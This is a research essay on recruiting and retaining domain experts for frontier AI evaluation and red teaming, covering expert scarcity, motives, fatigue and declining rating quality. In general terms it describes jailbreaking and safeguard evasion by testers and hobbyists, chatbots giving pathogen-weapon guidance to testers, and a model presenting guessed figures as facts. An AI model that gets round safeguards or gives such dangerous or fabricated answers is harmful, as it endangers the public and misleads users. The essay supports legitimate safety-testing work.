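# Keeping domain experts engaged in frontier model evaluation and red teaming

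## What do domain experts do in frontier model testing, and why are they scarce?

A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models at a given time. Before release, the companies that build these models, outside organisations and some governments test what the models can do and whether they could help someone cause serious harm. Much of this testing is automated, but automated tests cannot easily establish whether a model's advice on growing cells in a laboratory would work, or whether its reading of a contract would hold up in court. Testers therefore use domain experts, who have professional or research-level knowledge of a field such as virology, network security or law and are hired for that knowledge rather than for skill in AI. The experts' questions, attacks, grades, reports and comparison scores are safety data, which companies and governments use to judge a model's risk.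 If experts stop taking part or stop making an effort, those judgements will be based on worse data.

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves. Many evaluations are benchmarks, which give every model the same fixed set of tasks so that scores can be compared. In red teaming, people or programs act as adversaries to find harmful behaviour or weak safeguards. Unlike a benchmark, a red team can adapt to the model it is testing. But when a red team finds no problems, that is only weak evidence that none exist. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific review of AI risks, red teams often miss bugs, especially when they have limited access or resources.

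Cheaper substitutes for experts work for some jobs, but *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) argues against relying on them for more. Crowd workers can label images or sort positive reviews from negative ones, but they cannot reliably judge whether health advice is clinically appropriate. An AI judge that experts had not calibrated agreed far less with the experts' consensus on every measure. Anthropic saw the problem in practice when testing Claude Mythos 5.1, according to the model's September 2026 system card, the document a company publishes about a model's abilities and safeguards. The model made scaling errors of a factor of ten or more and gave yield figures that turned out to be guesses. Users who knew how to challenge it tended to catch the errors, while the others carried them forward.

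### Five kinds of work

Domain experts first write the questions. SecureBio, an organisation that tests models for biological risk, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026 with several expert-written question sets. One set covers everyday laboratory methods that a panel of experts had picked as essential, such as the western blot, a standard way of detecting a protein. A question might describe a blot that came out blank and ask what went wrong. The writer must also decide what counts as a correct answer. For another SecureBio set, of 96 open questions, graders check each reply against a list of what it must and must not contain. Such projects can be very large. *Xpertbench* (2026), a benchmark of professional tasks, drew on more than 1,000 specialists, including doctors, lawyers and accountants.

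Red teamers write prompts too, but they do so to find failures. In one example from *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024), people testing GPT-4o's speech feature found that the model sometimes replied in an imitation of the user's voice. OpenAI then built safeguards and an automatic test to detect departures from the preset voices. Red teamers also judge the model's replies and write them up, usually in a fixed format and often with a risk level and the reasoning behind it.

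Expert probing is more open-ended. Specialists use the model as they would in their own work, then judge how much it would help someone in their field. In SecureBio's test of GPT-5.5, the model received a description of some samples and a research aim, and proposed a series of experiments. The plan largely matched a real, still unpublished follow-up study. Only someone with access to that study could have made the comparison, and no answer key would have contained it.

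An exercise that Anthropic ran with the firm Frontier Design Group suggests that grading against a rubric, a written scale that fixes what each mark requires, is less mechanical than it looks. Five PhD biologists, each working with a specialist in language models, had 16 hours to plan how to make crops resistant to a hypothetical engineered fungus. Two of the teams included plant pathologists and three had general microbiologists. Independent experts graded all five plans and could not reliably tell the plant pathologists' work from the microbiologists', although the plant pathologists scored slightly higher and spotted a trade-off between resistance genes that the model had missed. Experts' grades also serve to train cheaper graders. In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written in 2024, the UK government's AI Security Institute describes having domain experts write the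 rubrics and a language model apply them, and checking the model's scores against those of human experts.

Finally, experts take the tests themselves to provide a human baseline, the score with which a model's score is compared. For *SciPredict* (2026), researchers asked people to predict the results of experiments in biology, chemistry and physics, explain their reasoning and state their confidence. The participants then answered again with relevant background knowledge. They were a separate group from the experts who wrote the questions, and each answered questions in their own subfield. About three-quarters held doctorates and 8% had only a bachelor's degree, so even a careful study can define "expert" broadly. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, requires developers to state the participants' number, qualifications and field, and how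 they were recruited.

Domain experts also take part in uplift studies, experiments that compare how well people do a task with and without an AI model. They may design the task, score the results or serve as participants.

Organisations use these terms differently, so two developers can both report expert red teaming but mean rather different work. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) divides outside assessment into three forms. In an independent evaluation, an outside team uses its own methods to reach its own finding about a capability or risk. In a methodology review, outsiders check the company's methods and evidence without repeating the work. OpenAI chose a methodology review when testing how dangerous a malicious user could make its gpt-oss models by further training, because few organisations outside the large laboratories could have run the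 experiments. In expert probing, specialists try out their own scenarios on the model and fill in surveys about how useful it was. OpenAI distinguishes this from red teaming, a term it reserves for stress-testing particular safeguards. The AI Security Institute, by contrast, counts probing as a method of red teaming, and Anthropic's "expert red teaming" of Mythos 5.1 consisted largely of specialists scoring how much help the model gave them.

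### Six ways of engaging an expert

AI developers employ some experts as staff. OpenAI's *Biosafety Red Teaming Specialist*, an undated job advertisement, asks for at least eight years of technical experience with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks. The person hired shapes the tests, judges the quality of red teamers' reports and looks for outside experts to bring in.

Others are direct contractors, whom a study's researchers recruit and pay themselves. *TasteVal* (2026), which compares the experimental judgement of AI systems with that of human researchers, recruited 24 people with recent experience at places such as Google DeepMind, NVIDIA and Oxford. Each had 4 to 16 paid hours to read up on the field before seeing the task. Platform contractors work less closely with the researchers. The biologists who provided the human baseline for *ABC-Bench* (2026), a set of computer-based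 biology tasks, worked through the freelance marketplace Upwork for a flat fee per finished task. The researchers reviewed their résumés beforehand and used the platform's screenshots to check that nobody was consulting an AI model.

Bounty programs pay only for findings that meet stated conditions. OpenAI's biology bounty accepts applications from researchers and also invites known experts. A staff specialist reviews each eligible submission for severity and novelty before any award.

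Evaluation organisations such as SecureBio employ experts who assess models for multiple developers. Three of its PhD scientists, with 36 years of laboratory work between them, spent about 22 hours in conversation with GPT-5.5. Demand for this work is rising. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reported for the US broadcaster NPR that Anthropic and OpenAI were both expanding their work with outside evaluators. The last group, government specialists, can draw on national security information that no company has. The AI Security Institute builds such information into its tests, and OpenAI works with both the institute and its American counterpart, CAISI.

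Work done under one of these arrangements is often used in another. SecureBio helped build the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions on practical laboratory work. Anthropic ran it on Mythos 5.1, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on another developer's model, also includes it. A fairly small number of virologists thus supplied a test for much of the industry, and any careless mistakes they made would have affected every evaluation that used it.

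### Why there are so few

Anthropic's *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023) describes an early project in which the company spent more than 150 hours over six months working with leading biosecurity experts on biological risk. The experts, some with decades of experience, first helped define which information would be dangerous, in what combination, and how accurate it would have to be. They learned to converse with the model and get round its safeguards, using a secure interface without the usual monitoring. The project also produced quantitative tests for later use, and it ended with more experiments to run than it had started with. Anthropic estimated that, in general, subject and AI specialists would together need 100 hours or more for each domain.

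A hundred and fifty hours is less than four weeks of one person's full-time work. A company can easily afford that much labour, but those particular experts are hard to get, and they are still needed. In 2023 Anthropic thought the models' effect on biological misuse was probably small but growing fast. By August 2026, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* described a model that outperforms experts on some highly complex biological tasks and could give a malicious user significant uplift.

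The relevant knowledge is narrow as well as deep, so a doctorate in the right field is not enough. The *Beam Model Technical Report* says that the median expert biologist scored below 31% on SecureBio's test about human pathogens, even though the questions were chosen to fit each biologist's specialty. Some tasks also require a combination of skills that is hard to find. The *ABC-Bench* contractors, for example, needed hands-on molecular biology experience and at least two years of Python programming. For one RNA design challenge in the Mythos 5.1 tests, Anthropic's partner Dyno Therapeutics had a comparison group of 57 people, which it had been assembling since 2018. The expertise required also rises as models improve because, as Ahmad and colleagues point out, judging the risk in a more sophisticated answer takes more knowledge. By the time of SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing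 Report*, the model was outscoring every human expert on each of the organisation's four knowledge tests.

These panels are so small that one expert's opinion can matter a great deal. Two of the chemistry experts who tried Mythos 5.1 found its help comparable to a knowledgeable expert's. A third expert gave it a zero, which meant it offered nothing useful beyond textbooks and a simple web search.

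Experts' time is also expensive. The best account of how this affects research is *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (2026) by Paskov, Wei and colleagues, a project led from the research institute RAND. They approached 53 people with experience of running uplift studies and interviewed 16 of them in July and August 2025. The interviewees discussed 16 studies, six of which dealt mainly with biology. One interviewee, who was studying how AI affects legal work, recruited law students because practising lawyers were too expensive. Others said they had accepted smaller and less representative groups to keep participants in the study. When the question concerns criminals or hostile states, researchers cannot recruit the people they care about at any price, so they must use students or professionals, whose motives are quite different, as stand-ins.

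These interviews show the problem from the recruiter's side. The 16 interviewees ran studies, almost all were based in the United States, and only one worked at an AI company. They can say what they failed to obtain and what they settled for, but not why a particular lawyer or virologist turned them down. The field is so small that interviewees, when asked to suggest others, often named people already on the list.

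Vetting shrinks the pool further, because it excludes even excellent scientists who cannot or will not work under security and confidentiality rules. Work on dangerous biology exposes people to information hazards (true information that could help someone cause harm if it spread) and to unreleased models that are commercial secrets. Anthropic concluded in 2023 that such red teaming needs trusted partners and strong information security. OpenAI's outside assessors sign non-disclosure agreements. At the AI Security Institute, only people on named lists see the material for a given piece of work, and staff use code names for companies and testing exercises.

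Most of these people also have another career, and testing takes time from it. A university virologist advances through papers and grants, and a week spent questioning a model under a confidentiality agreement may yield neither. This is an inference from how academic careers work; none of these studies measured it. Early access to models can also be an incentive to take part, and Ahmad and colleagues worry that it gives red teamers with their own research or business interests an unfair advantage.

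Short testing windows make these problems worse. A specialist with patients or a laboratory to look after will find it much harder to clear next week than to spread the same number of hours over a term. SecureBio had access to GPT-5.5 for eight days. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) describes how, until recently, outside evaluators often received only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo is now moving towards placing its own people inside companies, with access like an employee's.

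### Taking part, staying and working well

Agreeing to take part, staying until the work is finished, and working well throughout are separate aspects of expert involvement, and a project can succeed at one but fail at another. Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues (2026), in *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation*, followed a university team building a teaching chatbot and found experts who had joined willingly but still grew tired of repetitive tasks.

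Keeping the same experts matters most when a test has to be repeated. *EuroExec* (2026), which compares models with expert judgement on business decisions, predicts that adding newer models will become steadily less feasible as it loses access to the experts who took part. A new panel would give different numbers. This loss of participants before a project ends, which researchers call attrition, can at least be measured by counting who is left.

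Poor effort is harder to see. For safety data, engagement means continuing to participate with real effort. Disengaged participants often satisfice, doing just enough for their work to be accepted. The details that *STREAM (ChemBio)* requires about a human baseline establish who the participants were, but a well-qualified participant can still rush. The AI Security Institute therefore treats incentives to perform well and attention checks as part of designing a baseline. If a virologist guesses on the last forty questions, the results still look like a complete set of answers from a qualified expert, and a model that beats that score will seem more expert than it is.

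## Why do specialists agree to take part, and what holds them back?

A virologist who joined a testing project out of curiosity will probably lose interest for different reasons from one who joined for the fee, so recruiters need to know why each one joined. *Summon a demon and bind it* (Inie, Stray and Derczynski, 2025), a study of people who attack language models, uses a common division of motives into intrinsic, where people do something because it interests them or they enjoy it, and extrinsic, where they do it for some other reason, such as a reward.

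Specialists' intrinsic motives for testing models include interest in the models, the chance to learn and concern about harm. Extrinsic motives include money, career advancement and access to unreleased models. Some motives are hard to classify. Inie and colleagues count concern as intrinsic, yet someone who tests a model to prevent an attack wants a result and may not enjoy the work at all. Access could fit either category. The University of Rochester announced in *GPT-4 Is Here* (2023) that its chemical engineer Andrew White had "privileged access" to GPT-4 as a paid red teamer. Early access might help the research of a chemist interested in AI and drug design, or the chemist might just enjoy it.

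### Teaching consultants at one university

The university chatbot project that Szymanski and colleagues followed is the most detailed case here of experts explaining why they helped build an AI system. The experts were teaching consultants at one private US university, not red teamers.

The study ran for 12 weeks, from June to August 2025. Its first author joined the development team, attended its daily meetings, read its messages and logged 70.8 hours of observation. Three developers were building a chatbot to advise lecturers on their teaching, which is what the consultants do in person. The developers first hoped to record real consultations but dropped the idea because getting consent would have taken extra work, recording might have harmed the service, and the teaching centre would have gained no direct benefit. A few staged conversations produced transcripts that took too much work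 to clean.

The team then built a simulator in which software played a lecturer with a problem and the consultant typed advice as if to a client. Eighteen experts did this at their own pace for hourly pay and wrote more than 130 dialogues. That was still too few to train a model, so the developers added synthetic conversations in the same style to bring the total to 1,000. Towards the end of the 12 weeks, the researchers held interviews of 45 to 60 minutes with all three developers, the scholar who set the project's direction and some of the experts.

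The experts' reasons for taking part included curiosity about AI, trust in the university, having the time, and pay. One wanted to be able to recommend the tool to lecturers as someone who knew its designers. Another, a self-described AI sceptic, was glad to be invited because sceptics were rare in such meetings. The scholar in charge did not use AI and was reluctant at first, but felt after every session that there had been something to learn.

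The experts repeatedly mentioned trust in the university. They were comfortable because colleagues led the project and nobody was trying to profit from it, and they said they would have been less comfortable giving their expertise to a commercial effort. That is a problem for frontier testing, since most frontier developers are companies. But the experts were describing how they would feel about a hypothetical project. Nobody had offered them a contract with an AI company, so it is unclear how many would have turned one down.

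Even with that trust, one consultant worried about giving "all my tips and tricks" to a simulator that was, in effect, meant to take over the consultant's job. Most of the experts doubted that a chatbot could replace them entirely, because lecturers sometimes come to them in distress and need discretion as well as advice. The work was also tiring, and one expert could manage only two or three dialogues at a time, in sessions of 15 to 20 minutes, before the problems began to repeat. This expert looked for unusual problems to stay interested, and suggested that speaking instead of typing would help.

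The remarks about tips and tricks and about fatigue both came from one person, whom the study calls Domain Expert 3. The same person wanted to recommend the tool and expressed the firmest trust in the university's leaders. This shows that someone can hold all these views and still take part, but it is weak evidence of how common any of them was. The interviews were also biased in two ways. The experts knew that the researcher belonged to the team, which may have made them politer, and the researchers chose interviewees from those who had already contributed, which excluded any consultant who had refused to use the simulator for fear of losing work.

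### People who attack models for fun

Inie and colleagues studied people much closer to red teaming. They interviewed 28 people in December 2022 and January 2023, just after the release of ChatGPT had made attacking language models a popular pastime. They started with the most active participants in public online discussions of jailbreaking (getting round a model's restrictions) and asked each to suggest others. The interviewees included professors, software engineers, an artist, a penetration tester (someone who breaks into computer systems to find their weaknesses) and a person who managed inventory at a cannabis farm. A few worked on professional red teams, but most attacked models in their own time.

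More than half of the participants attacked models simply for fun. Between 7 and 13 (the researchers did not give exact counts) were also worried about what might happen if nobody did so openly. One wanted the public to see that OpenAI's chief executive did not have the technology under control. Curiosity motivated much of the activity, and one participant described getting absorbed for an hour or two in something they had not meant to try.

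The same participant also said, "I want somebody to hire me to do this." Another needed to understand the new models quickly to keep working in language processing. Many mentioned the social credit they got from adding something useful to the discussion, and one had written a post about ChatGPT that 100,000 people saw. Professional red teamers were also paid. So red teamers can care about the work and also want something from it.

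Inie and colleagues found mostly intrinsic motives, which is unsurprising because they sought out people who were already red teaming models in public, most of them unpaid. Participants also chose their own targets and could stop when they got bored. Apart from the security specialists, few resembled the virologists and lawyers whom developers recruit for their knowledge of another field.

Later interview studies do not fill that gap. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) draws on interviews with 22 practitioners in eight countries. All had a background in computer science, and 15 were PhD students. For *Organization Matters* (2025), Ren, Cheon and Li interviewed 17 people in or close to red teaming in China, with an average age of 26. The questions were mainly about how organisations run the work, and only one participant was a domain expert, in risk and crisis management.

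Journalists have interviewed some of the experts who tested GPT-4 before its release. For *OpenAI's red team*, a Financial Times report, Murgia (2023) spoke to more than a dozen of the 50 or so academics and other experts involved, including a chemist, a lawyer and several security specialists. Each had spent between 10 and 40 hours on the work over several months, and most had earned about $100 an hour. They shared a concern about how fast language models were improving and about the risks of connecting them to outside sources of information. But the testing itself may well have made them more worried, so their concern may not explain why they joined. Not all of them had sought the work. Paul Röttger, who studied online hate speech, told the start-up news site Sifted that OpenAI had approached him.

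### The fear of training a replacement

The consultant's unease about tips and tricks is now common in a large industry, in which AI companies buy training data from firms that hire professionals to write it. According to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026), reprinted from The New York Times, one of these firms, Mercor, pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day to help make their own jobs obsolete. That averages a little over $130 each a day. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes the workforce for such projects as a mix of professionals facing layoffs, underemployed writers, full-time employees with a side job and recent graduates with advanced degrees.

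Money can overcome specialists' fear of training their replacements, at least for a while. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), the Chinese news site 凤凰网's translation of a feature from The Verge and New York Magazine, describes Katya, a content marketer who had lost her work to ChatGPT. The idea of training a model to do that same work depressed her, but she needed money and somewhere to live, so she signed. She then found that she liked the job, because dealing with the model was interesting and the pay was good. Futurism, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that Katie Williams, a video editor who had spent six months captioning and rating clips for Mercor, joked that she was training AI to take her job someday.

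Other people leave, including Carolina Perez Sands, a speech and language pathologist who trained models in Portuguese and creative writing for Mercor. According to Human Resources Director's *When the people training AI are training themselves out of a job* (2026), the model learned her corrections within about a week and she no longer had to make them. She decided that she was making it "more of a monster" and took a job in sales. Another worker in the Verge feature, in a passage that Almost Social (2026) reproduced, worried less about AI itself than about insecure platform work, of the kind that taxi drivers and couriers already do, spreading to professionals.

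All these people were producing training data, which safety testers don't necessarily do. If a biologist finds a prompt that makes a model give dangerous advice, the developer can use it to teach the model to refuse, which does little to automate the biologist's job. But a developer could in principle use an answer key for laboratory troubleshooting to teach the model that skill.

Experts may not be able to tell whether their work is for safety testing. Katya's project involved writing questions for a chatbot, composing ideal answers and listing the criteria a good answer must meet. Specialists who write safety evaluations do much the same tasks. Her managers called the customer only "the client" and never told her what the project was for. A lawyer who receives a similar brief from a similar firm might reasonably assume the worst, even if the client wants a safety test. Applying these accounts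 to safety work is an inference, since none of these workers was testing models for danger.

As an inexpensive remedy, Szymanski and colleagues recommend that consent forms state whether an expert's contributions will go into training, evaluation or a finished product, and that agreements limit where the material may be used. They did not test whether this would persuade more experts to join. It would at least let specialists act on a preference for testing models but not training them.

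### Biology, cybersecurity and law

None of these studies used the same questions for biologists, security researchers and lawyers, so any comparison between the fields is an inference from separate, uneven accounts.

Biologists have spoken most openly about danger to the public. The Star's *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026), another New York Times reprint, describes how David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist, tested an unreleased chatbot for an AI company one evening in the summer of 2025. The chatbot explained how to make a notorious pathogen resist treatment and how to release it in a transit system. Relman was so shaken that he went for a walk. Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who has consulted for Anthropic and OpenAI, argues that companies cannot fix dangers that no expert has warned them about, which gives experts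 who agree with him a moral reason to take part.

The same concern makes the work harder to talk about. Relman withheld the name of the pathogen for fear of inspiring an attack, and a confidentiality agreement prevented him from naming the chatbot. Esvelt considered some of his conversations with chatbots too dangerous to share. A Midwestern scientist who had obtained instructions for making a virus that once caused a pandemic would speak only anonymously because he feared professional reprisal. The experts and the companies also disagree about what counts as dangerous. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google said the conversations shown to the newspaper were not detailed enough to enable someone to cause harm. Relman's client added some safeguards after his tests, but he thought them insufficient. A biologist who takes part in testing out of concern for the public has a reason not to return if the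 company does too little about the findings.

Security researchers are used to breaking things with others. *White House is working with hackers to 'jailbreak' ChatGPT's safeguards* (O'Brien, 2023) reported on plans for a public hacking event for which OpenAI, Google, Nvidia and Anthropic had agreed to provide models. Inie and colleagues describe HackAPrompt, a global competition with ten levels of difficulty, in which players usually had to make a model print a boastful phrase. They found that attackers borrowed freely from one another, took care to give credit and posted their successes on social media. Only one participant recalled any criticism for publicising jailbreaks, on one occasion.

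A testing project that offers a clear target and a way to compare results should appeal to many security researchers. Strict secrecy will probably put some of them off, because it prevents them from getting recognition for a clever attack. A biologist who has found a working recipe for a pathogen, however, has good reason not to publicize it. These are inferences about typical habits, and plenty of security professionals work under confidentiality agreements without complaint.

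There is much less evidence on law. Sifted reported that OpenAI hired legal specialists to test GPT-4, partly to stop it from giving bad legal advice. Boru Gollo, a lawyer in Nairobi and the team's only African tester, told Murgia that the model could be prejudiced when he asked it about particular groups. Neither account explains why a lawyer would agree to such work.

The obstacles are easier to infer. Lawyers have a professional duty to keep their clients' affairs confidential, so they cannot paste a real case into a test. Inventing a case or thoroughly disguising a real one takes time, and the disguise may remove the details that made the case a good test. The teaching consultants, who are the nearest parallel, also had to protect what their clients told them, and the developers ended up with simulated conversations instead of real ones. Lawyers may also fear automation more than laboratory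 biologists do, because a model that can draft a contract does work that clients pay lawyers for, while a person or machine still has to carry out any experiment that a model explains.

### Does mission matter more than money?

Recruiters tend to offer specialists both pay and a worthwhile cause. When OpenAI (2023) advertised for outside experts to join its Red Teaming Network, it presented the work as an opportunity to shape the development of safer AI and promised to pay members for each project. The commitment could be as small as five hours a year, but members had to accept that their work would often fall under a non-disclosure agreement or stay confidential indefinitely. OpenAI also listed passion for improving AI safety among its selection criteria, so applicants had an incentive to say they cared about it.

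The interviews give some support to the popular claim that mission matters more to red teamers than money, if the claim means only that they emphasise interest and concern when asked about their motives. But recruiters need to know whether a more worthwhile purpose would attract more experts than a higher fee, and the interviews provide almost no evidence about that. People may give the reason that reflects best on them, or may not know which reason decided it.

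Pay is hard to separate from other motives in these projects. Every consultant who used the teaching simulator was paid by the hour, so we cannot tell how many would have taken part unpaid. The professors and lawyers who tested GPT-4 are unlikely to have been attracted only by a few thousand dollars spread over several months. They might still have refused to work for nothing, since a fee can also help a professional justify the hours to an employer or family. The hobbyists whom Inie and colleagues interviewed did work unpaid, but they had no deadline, confidentiality agreement or fixed list of prompts.

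Mercor's workforce suggests that good pay can attract professionals to AI work even when they know nothing of its purpose or dislike what they do know. Those contractors may need the money more than a tenured virologist does, however. Katya's case also makes motives harder to rank, because money brought her in and she became interested in the work later. A mission might also begin to motivate people only after they join. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (2025) recommends presenting red teaming as part of a larger mission to protect users and society, to safeguard testers' mental health. The paper bases this proposal on parallels with other professions and calls for empirical research on the subject.

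Nearly all of this evidence leaves out people who refuse. For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, only 3 of the 16 industry practitioners invited agreed to an interview, compared with 19 of the other 60 people invited. Inie and colleagues approached 12 practitioners who were not men, and only 4 agreed. These people declined interviews, not testing jobs, but the pattern shows how easily a study can miss part of a field. A study of red teamers' motives will not include a lawyer who declines the work because the fee is half her usual rate, or a biologist who declines because he distrusts the company. Their absence could make money or mission look less important than it is, and nobody can say which error is larger.

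A recruiter could find out what persuades specialists to take part by randomly varying the fee and the description of the project's purpose across invitations, then counting who accepts. Researchers have run experiments on pay with crowd workers, but the accounts of specialists include no similar experiments. In a field with only a few dozen suitable virologists, such a trial would detect only large differences, but recruiters could still ask everyone who declines for a one-line reason. Until someone collects such answers, it would be rash to offer experts less money on the assumption that they care about the cause.

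## What wears down their effort over a long engagement?

Experts may put in less effort even when they still care about the cause that brought them in. A biologist who badly wants to prevent an attack may still skim the sixtieth answer of the evening. Boredom, tiredness, confusion about the task, discouragement and distress can all have this effect, and a remedy for one, such as more varied prompts for boredom or counselling for distress, may do nothing for another.

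Nobody seems to have followed domain experts through months of frontier model testing, so the evidence comes from studies of people who rate search results, students who label tweets, doctors who review papers and workers who read harmful content for a living.

### Repetition and mental load

The teaching consultant who could manage only two or three simulated dialogues at a time had a common problem. The largest body of evidence on it comes from Microsoft's search engine, Bing. In *The Crowd is Made of People*, Thomas, Kazai and colleagues (2022) analysed several hundred thousand scores, from 0 (bad) to 100 (perfect), that judges had given to web pages. These judges were better prepared than most crowd workers. They had read tens of pages of guidelines and passed a qualifying test, and auditors kept checking their work. They were also paid by the hour, so they had little reason to rush.

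The judges still tired. Over a session, which Thomas and colleagues defined as a run of work with no break longer than an hour, the average score rose by 1.09 points an hour, the scores became more alike, and the judges spent less time on each page. Practice might explain the faster work, but practised judges should still give good and bad pages different scores. The researchers think that tired judges found it easier to assume a page was adequate than to check. If the trend held for four hours, it would add about four points to the average score, while two versions of the search engine usually differ by only a few.

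The time of day had a larger effect. Average scores ranged from 3.8 points below the overall mean in the early hours of the morning to 2.7 points above it in the daytime. The difference remained after the researchers allowed for different judges working at different hours. Judgements drifted, but nobody knew the right score for these pages, so the data do not show which judgements were wrong.

Both effects could apply to experts who test models after a day at their main job. The effects would probably differ in size, because rating a web page is a much smaller task than checking a laboratory protocol.

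Boredom may also lead people to switch between tasks. More than half of Bing's judges worked on at least two kinds of task within any twelve-minute window. Judges matched the known answers about 0.3 percentage points less often for each additional kind of task they took on in a day. But they may switch because they are already doing badly, and Thomas and colleagues do not claim that switching causes the errors.

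Varied work can still be exhausting. *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (Kim, Lim and colleagues, 2026) asked 20 students and graduates of regional South Korean universities to spend 45 minutes making chatbots express the common prejudice against people like themselves. They rated their effort at 8.4 out of 10 and the mental demand at 7.0. Yet 14 wanted more time, and only one asked to stop early. The hard work did not put them off, but the task was new to them and they did it only once.

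For each chatbot conversation, the teaching consultants had to read the whole exchange, decide which criteria applied, give a rating and justify it. Szymanski and colleagues report that this was so tedious that the developers took over the rating.

### Unclear tasks

The same consultants attended workshops to improve the criteria an AI judge would use to grade the chatbot. Many had trouble remembering that they were evaluating the criteria and not the chatbot. One said it took a while to work out "what we were actually evaluating". Another called the process intense and wanted to see the criteria beforehand. When they lost track, they tended to fall back on what they themselves would want from the chatbot. A confused expert may therefore answer the wrong question while working carefully and at a normal pace.

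In red teaming, experts may also be unsure what counts as a failure. In *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse*, written for the data company Scale AI, Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli (2026) advise testers to agree on what counts as a violation before they start, because harmful code can look much like legitimate code. Even Kim and colleagues' participants, who knew the prejudice from experience, rated 14 of their 82 attacks as ambiguous. Without a clear rule, an expert has to judge each borderline case afresh and guess what the client wants. Thomas and colleagues suggest that people who design tasks often know them too well to foresee what will confuse others, so the client may not notice the problem.

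None of these studies measured whether confused experts later stopped trying. It seems likely that some would, especially if nobody answered their questions.

### Does quality fall over months?

People often assume that quality falls as a project drags on. In one small project it fell steeply. Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, had three undergraduates label the sentiment of about 3,500 tweets in Setswana, their native language. The students worked through seven batches, and the researchers measured how far they agreed with a statistic known as kappa:

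κ = (P − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k)

P is the share of pairs of labels that match, and k is the number of possible labels, here five. Kappa is 1 when everyone agrees and 0 when they agree no more often than they would by choosing at random. Kappa fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the last, so the share of matching pairs fell from about 94% to 68%.

Two of the students increasingly gave the same label several times in a row, which the researchers call autopilot. The tweets do not seem to have been the cause, since agreement varied little with their length or with how hard their language was to identify. Speed was a poor warning sign, because the students sped up most between the first and second batches, when agreement held steady.

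Boredom was probably not the only cause. The sharpest drop came in a batch that coincided with tests and assignment deadlines, and the students spread the last batch over a month as the end of the semester approached. Agreement was 0.98 for tweets that all three labelled within a minute and 0.65 for those they labelled more than a day apart. Abdulmumin and colleagues consider this gap in time the best predictor of disagreement, but the long gaps came mostly in the late batches, when the students were also busier and perhaps more bored. The near-perfect agreement within a minute may even have come from students sitting together and talking, although the software hid their labels from one another.

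The longest record of expert work here comes from peer review. Michael Callaham and Charles McCulloch studied nearly 15,000 reviews that 1,500 clinicians and researchers wrote for the *Annals of Emergency Medicine* between 1994 and 2008. According to Times Higher Education's *Time and experience are no friends of peer review*, editors had rated each review on a five-point scale, and the analysis allowed for differences in how strictly they marked. *That Certain Age* (Davis, 2011) reports that 92% of the reviewers got worse, but by an average of only 0.04 points a year. Over a six-month engagement, that would be a decline of 0.02 points, too small for a client to notice.

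Callaham's earlier *Training and Experience of Peer Reviewers* (2007) gave a more positive account of the journal's reviewers. Good reviewers on average stayed good for many years, while a modest proportion deteriorated. The two findings are compatible if nearly all reviewers got slightly worse and a few got much worse.

The reasons for the decline are uncertain. Callaham and McCulloch suggested ageing and competition from more attractive duties, and Davis found the loss of motivation more convincing. Retraction Watch's *do peer reviewers get worse with experience* (2010) adds two more of their suggestions, that reviewers' knowledge goes out of date and that reviewers make up their minds too early. *Peer Review*, an overview of the practice, mentions that editors may also have come to expect more. In that case the reviews themselves need not have got worse. One reader of Davis's article objected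 that the ratings measured how helpful a review was, not whether the reviewer reached the right verdict.

These peer reviewers resemble domain experts in their knowledge but had a much lighter workload, averaging about ten reviews each over 14 years. Their record suggests that expert judgement doesn't wear out simply because time passes, but we can't tell from it what 15 hours a week of model testing would do.

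Experts can tire during each session and still do work of stable quality over months, because they rest in between. Suppose an expert starts each session at quality *a* and loses *b* for every hour worked. The average quality of a session lasting *T* hours is then *a* − *bT*/2, so it falls over the months only if the expert starts arriving less fresh, tires faster or works longer sessions. An approaching deadline might make sessions longer, for example, or other work might leave the expert tired before a session starts, as exam pressure may have done to the Setswana students.

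A project can also miss a real decline because people leave. At Callaham's journal, the average rating stayed constant while individual reviewers got worse, because new recruits scored higher than the people they replaced. In a small panel, this can happen without new recruits. Suppose five graders are rated 4.5, 4.4, 4.2, 3.9 and 3.0, an average of 4.0. All five then drop by 0.2, and the lowest-rated one quits. The remaining four average 4.05, so the panel seems to have improved although every member got worse.

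Some experts will turn down further assignments before their work gets worse. Fox, Albert and Vines (2017), in *Recruitment of reviewers is becoming harder at some journals*, examined six journals in ecology and evolution. The share of invitations that led to a review fell steadily at four of them, and the average dropped from 56% in 2003 to 37% in 2015. Zupanc (2023), in *It is becoming increasingly difficult to find reviewers*, found no such decline at a physiology journal between 2014 and 2021, but late reviewers came to miss their deadlines by about twice as many days. Lateness may be an early sign that an expert has too much to do.

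### When the model almost never fails

Red teamers look for failures, and the best models now produce few. Oathout and colleagues report results on 1,849 prompts that asked models for help with cyber misuse. The leading open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, produced a violation 44% of the time, compared with less than 1% for each of the two best closed models. Someone reading all the replies from either closed model would find at most 18 violations.

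People who search for rare things tend to miss them, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* recounts the original experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, in which people missed 7% of targets when 50% of displays contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

Psychologists explain such errors with two quantities. Sensitivity is how well a person can tell a target from everything else, and the criterion is how much evidence the person needs before reporting one. If H is the share of targets that people report and F is the share of empty displays on which they wrongly report one, then:

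sensitivity = z(H) − z(F)
criterion = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

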